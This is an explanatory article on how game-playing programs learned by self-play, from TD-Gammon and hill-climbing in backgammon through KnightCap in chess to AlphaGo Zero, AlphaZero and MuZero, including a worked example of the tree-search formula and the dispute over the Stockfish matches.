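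Rollouts also changed how people played. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a throw of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 almost always used the 1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point, which was called slotting. This left the piece exposed, but if the opponent missed it, the player could build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon instead split the two pieces at the far end of the board by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured the split, a few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

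In another case, the program disagreed with a move by Joe Sylvester, the world's highest-rated player, in the final of a 1988 tournament. Three world-class commentators had approved the move at the time. A rollout put the program's alternative ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, but TD-Gammon itself played the rollout games, so the result was not an independent check.

### Why it worked

The results surprised Tesauro, partly because the network's estimates were not very accurate. They were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point, while the difference between a good move and a slightly worse one is often a hundredth. The errors did little harm because the positions a player chooses between are nearly identical, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount. In one of his examples, two possible moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. If the network estimates these at 0.842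 and 0.843, it picks the wrong move despite being almost exactly right. With much less accurate estimates of 0.719 and 0.621, it picks the right one.

Tesauro's other explanations concern backgammon. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can express the game's simplest ideas, such as that exposed pieces are bad and safe points are good. The network learned that sum first, and it then played better than a typical human beginner. Later it learned harder ideas, for instance that holding the 7 point is valuable early in the game but a liability once a player's other pieces are home. He expected the first step to be much harder in chess and Go, where a piece's worth depends more on its relation to other pieces.

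The dice helped TD-Gammon in several ways, one of which was exploration. The program always played the move it rated highest, without the occasional random moves that Sutton and Barto recommend. But three consecutive throws in the middle of a game can come out in 9,261 ways, so even an unchanging player keeps reaching new positions. By contrast, two copies of a chess program that always play the move they rate highest will repeat the same game until their weights change. They may settle into a strategy that works only in the few positions they visit, and neither copy will expose the flaws in the other's play.

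Dice also make games end. Backgammon pieces move only forward unless an opponent hits them, and with random throws even two random players finish within a few thousand moves. In a game without dice, two random players might move pieces back and forth forever unless the rules forbid it, and a game that never ends gives no result to learn from. Because of the dice, a small change in a backgammon position also usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning, whereas under perfect play every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, and a pawn on a different square can change the result. A network can fit gradual changes more easily than sudden ones.

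### Hill-climbing

If backgammon was well suited to self-play, a much cruder learner should also succeed at it. Pollack and Blair (1998) tested this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* by removing TD learning. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units, one output and 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero. They trained it by hill-climbing, a search that keeps any change that seems to be an improvement. They added small random changes to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, played the two against each other, and kept the challenger if it won more than half the games.

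They measured progress by playing against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The simplest version of hill-climbing improved quickly and then declined to mediocre play, because a few games of backgammon often fail to show which of two similar players is better, and a lucky novice could replace a proven champion.

Pollack and Blair first had the two networks play games in pairs, using the same dice with the sides reversed. They also stopped replacing the champion with a winning challenger, and instead moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's. With these changes the network won about a third of its games against Pubeval after 20,000 rounds, but then it began to falter. So they also raised the number of games a challenger had to win during training, from three out of four to five out of six and then seven out of eight. After 100,000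 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and the best network they produced won about 45%. When they repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one network was competitive. All ten were competitive after they changed the schedule to raise the requirement according to how often challengers were winning, instead of at fixed times.

They also tested whether it mattered that the opponent improved. Some networks trained against a fixed opponent, taken from an early, middle or late stage of the first run. Networks facing the weak early opponent learned quickly at first and then slowed, while those facing the strong late one learned slowly until they began to win. Networks that trained against their own current champion did better than any of these, because their chance of winning stayed near one half.

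Pollack and Blair think dice alone do not explain the result, since Monopoly has dice too. An early lead in Monopoly tends to grow, but a backgammon player can usually recover. They took positions from their network's games against itself and played each out with 200 dice sequences. While the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost every move still affected who won. In chess, an early blunder can settle a game and leave little to learn from the moves that follow.

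Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, add that copies playing each other can fall into unintended collusion. They may keep drawing, play only one style of game, or take turns letting each other win easily. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep pushing the players out of any narrow style, so this collusion is hard to sustain.

Tesauro (1998) replied in the journal with *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputing the claim that the two methods had reached similar levels. He ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval under the same conditions, and they won 51% of their games with 10 hidden units, 56% with 20 and 60% with 40. The 20-unit network was nearly identical in design to Pollack and Blair's. He estimated that the gap between its 56% and their 40–45% equals 400 to 550 rating points, about the distance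 between an average player and a world-class one.

Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41%. The weights had stayed very small, and with small weights the hidden units respond almost linearly, so the network behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs. Pubeval also uses weighted sums, one for the final race and one for the rest of the game. Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only the simple part of backgammon, while TD learning had learned the part that depends on context.

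His reply weakens the claim that TD learning was inessential, but much of the argument about backgammon still holds. A method that did not assign credit to individual moves learned, from wins and losses alone, to win two in five games against a solid program. Tesauro's own explanation of TD-Gammon had relied on the dice and on how much a simple formula can achieve. TD learning was also not necessary to beat Pubeval. *GP-Gammon* (2005) evolved programs by variation and selection, and one of them won 58% of 1,000 games against it.

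### KnightCap

Chess is a test of the argument because its rules and results are as certain as backgammon's, but it has no dice. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes KnightCap, a chess program trained against opponents on the internet. The researchers chose these opponents over self-play to avoid its tendency to converge too early on a narrow range of games.

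Chess programs depend on search, so the researchers adapted TD(λ) to it. The score a search gives a chess position is the evaluation of the position at the end of the line of best play, several moves ahead. Their version of TD(λ), called TDLeaf(λ), compares and corrects the evaluations of those end positions instead of the positions on the board. The evaluation was a weighted sum of many features, which was fast enough to compute for a deep search. KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen) and zero for all other features.

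KnightCap began at a rating of about 1650 on the Free Internet Chess Server. After 308 games over three days, it reached 2150, the level of a human master. The researchers repeated the experiment twice with similar results, though one run needed almost twice as many games, partly because the program had less memory. They then trained KnightCap by self-play for 600 games from the same starting weights. In a 100-game match, the self-play version scored only 11% against the version that had learned online, a gap of roughly 360 Elo points.

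Baxter and colleagues thought the online opponents helped in two ways. Most players on the server preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap faced stronger competition as it improved. Stronger players also steered it into positions that it misjudged, whereas self-play produced many nearly identical games. But opponents' blunders improved KnightCap's position through no skill of its own, so the researchers ignored sudden improvements unless the program had predicted the opponent's move.

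The lopsided score is weaker evidence about self-play than it seems, because KnightCap's self-play version trained on only 600 games, without any added randomness to replace the dice, while TD-Gammon learned from hundreds of thousands. Baxter and colleagues describe work by Beal and Smith (1997) that used self-play, with some random moves and a similar learning rule, to learn the values of the chess pieces. After about 2,000 games, its values were at least as good as the traditional ones, though this was a far simpler task than learning a full evaluation.

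KnightCap's results also depended heavily on its initial weights. When the researchers set every weight to the value of a pawn, its rating began at about 1250 and reached only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games against online opponents. In the original run, its rating stalled near 2150, mainly because it kept repeating weak openings. With a method for learning openings, it reached 2400 to 2500 on another server, but faster programs that searched more deeply still beat it routinely.

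Search matters much less in backgammon. The same researchers took a network that had learned by ordinary TD(λ) and trained it for 50,000 more games using a search that also covered the opponent's next throw and reply. In tests of 1,600 games each, the retrained network was no better than the original.

Early attempts at Go also had to add the randomness that dice give backgammon. In 1994, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski trained a Go network with TD(λ), choosing moves partly at random, and Tesauro called the early results encouraging. Self-play did not produce a superhuman Go program without training on human games until 2017, when AlphaGo Zero combined it with a tree search guided by its network.

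## AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, learned Go first from human games and then by self-play. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and became the first program to defeat a professional on a full-sized board. The following March a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), experts had expected programs to need at least ten more years to reach that level. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random moves and within two days overtook the version that had beaten Lee.

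In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and researchers had long doubted that anyone could build a usable evaluation function for Go.

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo in stages (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). They first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. They then had this network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The training made every move the network had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved network beat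 the original in more than 80% of games.

Finally, the team trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner. Training it on whole human games failed because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised the games. The team instead generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each.

AlphaGo's search used both its policy and value networks, but it worked better with the policy network trained only to copy human moves than with the stronger version trained further through self-play. The researchers suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the network to concentrate on a single best move. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo mainly by teaching it to judge positions.

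Before the match with Lee, AlphaGo sometimes misread a position and kept misreading it for many moves, which the team called delusions. David Silver, one of the program's designers, said in an online Q&A after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero that it was always tempting to fix the problem by adding Go knowledge. He said the team finally got rid of the delusions by using less knowledge and relying more on learning from play.

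### One network and a search

AlphaGo Zero uses one network instead of AlphaGo's two. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes the network's input as 17 grids of zeros and ones, each the size of the board. Eight grids show the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight show the same for the opponent, and one shows whose turn it is. The network needs some history because Go forbids certain repetitions, and the current position alone doesn't show which moves would cause them.

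The network has two outputs:

- The policy, *p*, gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing.
- The value, *v*, runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so an even position has a value of 0.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The method dates from 2006, and Plaat describes it as a shock to researchers who had grown up with minimax search. A minimax program tries every move, in case a harmless-looking one hides a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search samples moves and deliberately skips some, and it worked much better in Go. It is named after casino gambling because early versions judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo still did this for part of its evaluation, but AlphaGo Zero kept the tree and replaced the random games with its network's estimate of the position's value.

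A search consists of 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program picks one move after another by a fixed rule until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position once, giving a policy and a value. If the game is over there, the program scores the board by the rules and uses the actual result.
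3. The program goes back along the path. For each move on it, it adds one to the number of visits and updates the average value, reversing the sign at each turn because the game is zero-sum.

The rule in the first step picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the simulations through the move, and P is the probability the network's policy gives it. The total counts the visits to all the moves available in the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the policy and few visits so far. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits, so the choice of move depends more and more on average value.

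Suppose a position has three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has made 100 visits, so the square root of the visit count is 10.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10 / 75 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.30 × 10 / 25 = 0.12 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.10 × 10 / 3 = 0.33 | 0.03 |

The next simulation goes through move B. Move A has a better average and the network gives it a higher probability, but it already has three times as many visits as B. Move C has a large bonus, but both simulations through it turned out badly.

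If the simulation now reaches a position worth −0.42 to the player choosing among the three moves, B's average falls from 0.08 to 0.06. B's score drops to 0.176, just below A's 0.180, so the next simulation goes through A. If the new position had been worth 0.33, B's average would have risen to 0.09 and the search would have chosen B again.

After the 1,600 simulations, the program chooses its move by how often the search visited each one. A move's average value can be high by luck after two or three visits, but a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, and after that it plays the most visited one. It also adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that any move may be tried, though the search can still reject it. The random choices and the noise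 give the games some of the variety that dice give backgammon.

### What the network learns from a game

A game ends when both players pass, when it reaches 722 moves, or when one player resigns. AlphaGo Zero resigns clearly lost games to save computation. DeepMind disabled resignation in a tenth of the training games to check that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were winnable.

The program then stores each position of the game with two targets. The first, written π, is the share of visits that each move received in the search. The second, *z*, is the result from the point of view of the player to move, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

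loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, summed over all the moves, is smallest when the policy *p* equals the visit shares π. The third is a small penalty for large weights (k is 0.0001), which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

In the three-move example, suppose that B looks better as the search goes deeper, and the final visit counts are 390 for A, 1,200 for B and 10 for C. The targets are then about 0.24, 0.75 and 0.01, while the network's own probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The policy term is 1.04, and it would fall to 0.59 if the network matched the search exactly. Suppose also that the network valued the position at 0.1, and that the player chose B and went on to lose. The value term is then (−1 − 0.1)², or 1.21. The update lowers the network's value for the position but makes B more likely,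 despite the loss.

DeepMind trained the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, in batches of 2,048. After every 1,000 batches, it saved a copy of the network as a candidate. The candidate played 400 games against the best network so far, with both using the full search. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced the best network and took over generating games, 25,000 at a time. A candidate only as strong as the best network would pass this test by chance about once in 50 matches. Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment had needed a similar safeguard against challengers that won by luck.

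### The search as teacher

AlphaGo Zero's central idea is to train a network to match the choices it makes with the help of a search, because it plays much better with a search than without one. After training, a judgment that once took 1,600 simulations takes a single evaluation. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target to train toward. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay that connects the method with proposals for training safe AI systems, describes the policy as chasing a "moving target".

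A search can improve on a network's judgment because it combines many evaluations, which cancels some of the errors, and because positions a few moves ahead are often easier to evaluate. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished boards, which the program scores exactly. Early in training, the network's values are close to noise, so these scores and the results of whole games are the only reliable information. The network first learns to evaluate late positions. Searches from slightly earlier positions then use those evaluations, and the network gradually learns to evaluate earlier positions, as in the stone-taking game.

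AlphaGo Zero trains its policy on the output of its search and its value estimates on the result of every game. Earlier programs had relied mainly on one or the other. Samuel's checkers program learned from its search and hardly at all from results, while TD-Gammon learned from results but not from its search.

Learning only from who won, as the 2016 AlphaGo did in its self-play stage, is much harder. In a game of 150 moves, every move is judged by the same win or loss, so in the example above the training would have made B less likely because the player lost. Good moves win more often than bad ones, so the method works, but it needs many games. Introducing Eric Jang's episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts tree search, which suggests a better choice at every move, with training a language model only on whether its final answer was right, which requires working out which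 of 100,000 or more small steps produced that answer.

Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, learned from self-play by temporal differences, as TD-Gammon did, and reached only a weak amateur level.

Search may also explain why training was stable. The 2016 team had kept a pool of earlier versions as opponents to prevent forgetting. AlphaGo Zero played only against its current best version, yet Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly. In the online discussion, Silver said the team's first attempts at learning purely from self-play had been quite unstable. He credited the improvement to search, because training toward a much stronger player seemed less likely to undo earlier progress than making many small adjustments.

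Another researcher in that discussion, Thomas Anthony, had independently developed a very similar method called Expert Iteration. His program also learned stably, even without the store of old games, the random noise and the rotated boards, so he too credited the search. He reasoned that a network without search learns to steer toward any position that its opponent handles badly. With search, the opponent looks ahead into that position and may find a good reply before the other player learns to exploit the weakness. A critic objected that the AlphaGo Zero paper addressed the question in one line and included no experiment with the search removed from training. Anthony's tests rule out some other explanations, but they don't show what happens when the search is removed.

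### Two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights, and retellings often mix up the two runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Network size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| 100-game match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

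The smaller network passed the rating of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. Each player had two hours of thinking time, as in Lee's match in Seoul. The network that trained for 40 days played its match against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program that had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017. Many retellings wrongly credit the 40-day network with the 100–0 win, but DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* by Silver and Hassabis (2017), also dates that win to the third day.

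The researchers rated the larger network in a separate tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating | Hardware for playing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | not stated |

GPUs are graphics chips and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. The 327-point lead over Master corresponds to an expected score of about 87%, close to the 89 games that AlphaGo Zero won. The network without search played the move it rated most probable, and it was less than 100 points below the program that beat Fan Hui. Search added more than 2,000 points, so even after 40 days the network alone was far weaker than the player with search that it was learning to match.

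AlphaGo Zero needed 4 TPUs to play a game, but far more hardware to train. At 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games of about 150 moves each would take roughly nine years to play one after another, so a great many machines must have been playing at once during the three days of training.

The researchers included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the Elo calculation because ratings from self-play alone would have been unrealistically high. Silver also warned that AlphaGo, having trained against itself, was especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is indirect because DeepMind had announced the end of its public matches before it presented the program. AlphaGo Zero beat programs that had beaten the best humans, by margins that leave little doubt about its strength in normal play. However, other Go programs later lost to simple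 strategies, which shows that such matches can miss weaknesses.

DeepMind did not release the code, which Silver called too intricate to release, but outside programmers could work from the paper. Leela Zero, an open-source program that came out a week after DeepMind's announcement, closely reproduced the method. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes how volunteers' computers generated its self-play games and how each new network had to beat the current best before replacing it. Leela Zero's training ran until February 2021.

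### The same network trained on human games

To find out what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues took a network with the same design as the smaller AlphaGo Zero and trained it on games by human amateurs from the online server. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
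| Predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

A network that called every position even would have an error of 0.25 in predicting the winner. The human-trained network was better than the self-play network at predicting professional moves, but worse at predicting who would win. The main text of the author manuscript reverses the second result, but the error figures at the end are clear. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

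Tesauro had found the same pattern in backgammon. A network trained to copy people is not rewarded for finding a better move than the recorded one. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" suggested that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be qualitatively different from human play.

The comparison favoured self-play in several ways, though. The human games came from amateurs and recorded only the move the player chose, while AlphaGo Zero's own games included a search's evaluation of every move. To avoid memorisation, the researchers also gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human data. The experiment shows that self-play beat one way of copying amateurs, but it doesn't show how well a program could do by combining human games with the new method.

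AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human data helps. It used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and kept the hand-made inputs and random playouts of earlier versions. It reached an Elo rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, which suggests that human data was no advantage in the long run. The paper doesn't say how long Master trained, so a difference in training time may explain some of the gap.

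AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weaker evidence against using human data than it looks, because the two programs also had different network designs. To measure the effect of network design, the researchers trained four designs on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Using residual blocks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by more than 600 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee's design. Combining the policy and value networks into one raised it by around 600 more. Together, these gains nearly equal the gap of about 1,450 points between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. The gains may not simply add together, but a large part of the improvement had little to do with giving up human games. Silver said that training on human games alone could reach a surprisingly high level, though he considered self-play essential for going far beyond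 people.

### What it worked out for itself

In its first games AlphaGo Zero sometimes opened in the extreme corner of the board, which is close to the worst place to start. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones would survive, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. During training it found corner sequences that professionals had developed over centuries, and it later dropped some for previously unknown variations.

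AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps running. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, because people can follow a single forced line of moves in their heads. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, and early on it sometimes played a hopeless ladder to the far edge of the board. ELF OpenGo, a similar program, continued to mishandle them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

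### "Without human knowledge"

*Learning to Play* (2026), a later version of Plaat's textbook, calls AlphaGo Zero's training "truly learning from scratch". The researchers were more careful. Their paper lists everything about Go that they built in, either into the training or into the search:

- The exact rules. The program always knew which moves were legal and could compute the position that any move would lead to, which gave its search a perfect simulator of the game.
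- The scoring. The program trained under the unambiguous Tromp-Taylor rules.
- The shape of the board. The network's design suits a square grid, and its input arrived as one.
- The symmetries. Go is the same game if someone rotates or reflects the board, so each position in training could stand for eight. The search also rotated and reflected positions at random before the network evaluated them.
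- The equivalence of the two colours, apart from the points White receives for moving second. The network always saw the board from the side of the player to move.

AlphaGo Zero left out rules of thumb that earlier programs had relied on. For example, a player who fills in the empty points inside a group of their own stones may lose the whole group, and every previous program had forbidden such moves. AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid them.

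AlphaGo Zero's use of the Go board's symmetries was convenient but not essential. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, reports that this successor to AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee at Go without using them.

A more serious objection is that people built their knowledge of Go programs into the design. Its Monte Carlo tree search came out of research on computer Go. DeepMind tuned the search settings automatically using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The team had also spent years on versions of AlphaGo that learned from human games. When someone in the online discussion asked whether the team could have built AlphaGo Zero without those versions, Julian Schrittwieser, one of the designers, replied that the team had learned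 a lot from all of them and that the lessons came together in the new one.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" claims that the program received no human games and no advice about good play. It lists the knowledge of Go that the program did use, which another team would have to replace to teach it a different game of this kind. When asked whether the team had steered AlphaGo's training to fix particular weaknesses, Silver said that it had never used "human nudges". The claim holds on these terms, but the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title is broader than the claim.

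Silver and Hassabis argue for a program that needs no human data because, for some problems, such data may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The *Nature* paper adds that even good human data may limit what a program can learn. Both arguments apply most strongly outside games, where good examples are scarce.

The rules were the hardest item on the list to replace. Samuel's program and TD-Gammon also needed them, but AlphaGo Zero used them at every step of its search, up to 1,600 times before each move, to try out moves and take them back without affecting the game. The researchers described the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games in which both players see everything. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials, but a program cannot check an outcome in any of those fields as easily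 as it can score a Go board.

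## AlphaZero and MuZero: the same method on other games

Go suited AlphaGo Zero's network unusually well. The board looks the same from every side, all stones are alike, and every game ends in a win or a loss. In chess, pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and strong players often draw. Shogi also lets players put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero without most of the Go-specific parts, trained separately on each of the three games. Its successor, MuZero, did not need the rules for its search.

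### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

*Science* published the full account of AlphaZero in December 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe four main changes:

- **Draws.** AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose one move draws for certain, and another wins one time in ten and otherwise loses. A program that counted only wins would gamble, but AlphaZero rates the draw at 0 and the gamble at −0.8.
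- **Symmetry.** AlphaZero doesn't rotate or reflect the board in any of the games, even Go.
- **One network.** AlphaZero has no test matches between old and new networks. Training updates a single network continually, and the latest version always plays the games.
- **Shared settings.** AlphaZero uses the same network design and settings for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for shrinking the learning steps.

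Dropping the test match risked letting a bad update spoil the next batch of games, but repeated runs reached similar strength. The tree search and training loss stayed essentially the same, though each training search used 800 simulations instead of 1,600.

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned without human games, but it still received a good deal of information about each game. The 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, lists the exact rules, which the search used throughout, and inputs such as castling rights and repeated positions. The researchers also set a maximum length for chess and shogi games and scored longer games as draws.

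### Chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train each network. Every run lasted 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| First overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours |
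| Final opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

Stockfish, an open-source program, was the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo won the 2017 computer shogi championship. The 2017 account of AlphaZero reports 21 million Go games in 34 hours, while the 2018 account reports 140 million in 13 days. Yamashita (2019) pointed out the difference in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, and asked whether one figure was a typo.

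The later version of AlphaZero trained on 29 times as many Go games as its opponent, an AlphaGo Zero trained on only 4.9 million, though it used half as much search per move. This makes its result less impressive and weakens Silver and colleagues' argument that it had matched a program that used symmetry to get eight times as much data. The 2017 version is better evidence that the method can do without symmetry, because it won 60% of its games after training on 21 million. Neither version played the much stronger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

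Chess was the bigger surprise, because chess programs had relied on alpha-beta search for at least four decades. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second, compared with 60,000 for AlphaZero, and judged each with a weighted sum of hand-made features, as Samuel's checkers program had. The preprint suggests that averaging position evaluations made AlphaZero's search a better match for a neural network, which sometimes makes large mistakes. In alpha-beta search, one badly overrated position can decide the move.

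Self-play had worked in chess before AlphaZero, though KnightCap had done poorly with it. The AlphaZero preprint describes Meep, which trained by self-play from random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Giraffe, a program with a neural network, reached a similar level. Both programs used hand-made features and alpha-beta search. AlphaZero used neither and played far above master level.

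In chess, AlphaZero also rediscovered and frequently played the 12 most common human openings. By the end of training it most often played the Berlin Defence, a favourite of grandmasters. In shogi it frequently played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

### The dispute over Stockfish

The 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, a report for the website Chess.com, printed a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad had several complaints:

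- Each side had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed time made that work useless.
- Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already analysed, was much too small for that many threads.
- The version was a year old.

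He also called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading. Training used 5,000 chips, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that Stockfish had been running on the equivalent of his laptop. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, though he had no doubt that AlphaZero could have played better with more work.

DeepMind ran a new match for the 2018 paper. ChessBase, a chess software and news company, reported the new memory settings.

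| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Wins, draws, losses for AlphaZero | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Rating lead this implies | about 100 points | about 52 points |

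AlphaZero again won clearly, but its implied rating lead was half as large. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%.

AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it won matches played from the starting positions of the 2016 computer championship. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to McGourty's *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018), Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time or less.

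The time handicaps partly address the complaint about hardware, but they cannot fully resolve it because Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's chips. DeepMind also ran the matches itself and released only some of the games. But the dispute was about how far AlphaZero was ahead of the best conventional program, and nobody seriously doubted that it had taught itself to play at about that level or better.

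### MuZero

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise when a game is over and who won. MuZero replaces all of this with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, which *Nature* published in 2020, describe a network in three parts:

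1. The representation function turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any points the move earns.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

The search applies the first part once, to the real position. It then looks ahead with the other two and doesn't use a board again until it has chosen a move.

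MuZero trains its network on positions from finished games, feeding in the five moves the players made next. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares at that point in the game, and the predicted value with the game's result. Training adjusts all three parts of the network together to reduce these errors. It does not require the hidden state to resemble the board.

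In the stone-taking game, for example, the hidden state would only need to record the remainder when the number of stones is divided by three. That remainder determines who should win and which move is best, and the program can work out the next remainder from the current one and the move. The program could play perfectly with this model even though it could not recover the exact number of stones from it.

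MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, while using a smaller network to evaluate each position. The Go version had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but using its learned model it still played as well as a search that used the real rules when both had ten seconds.

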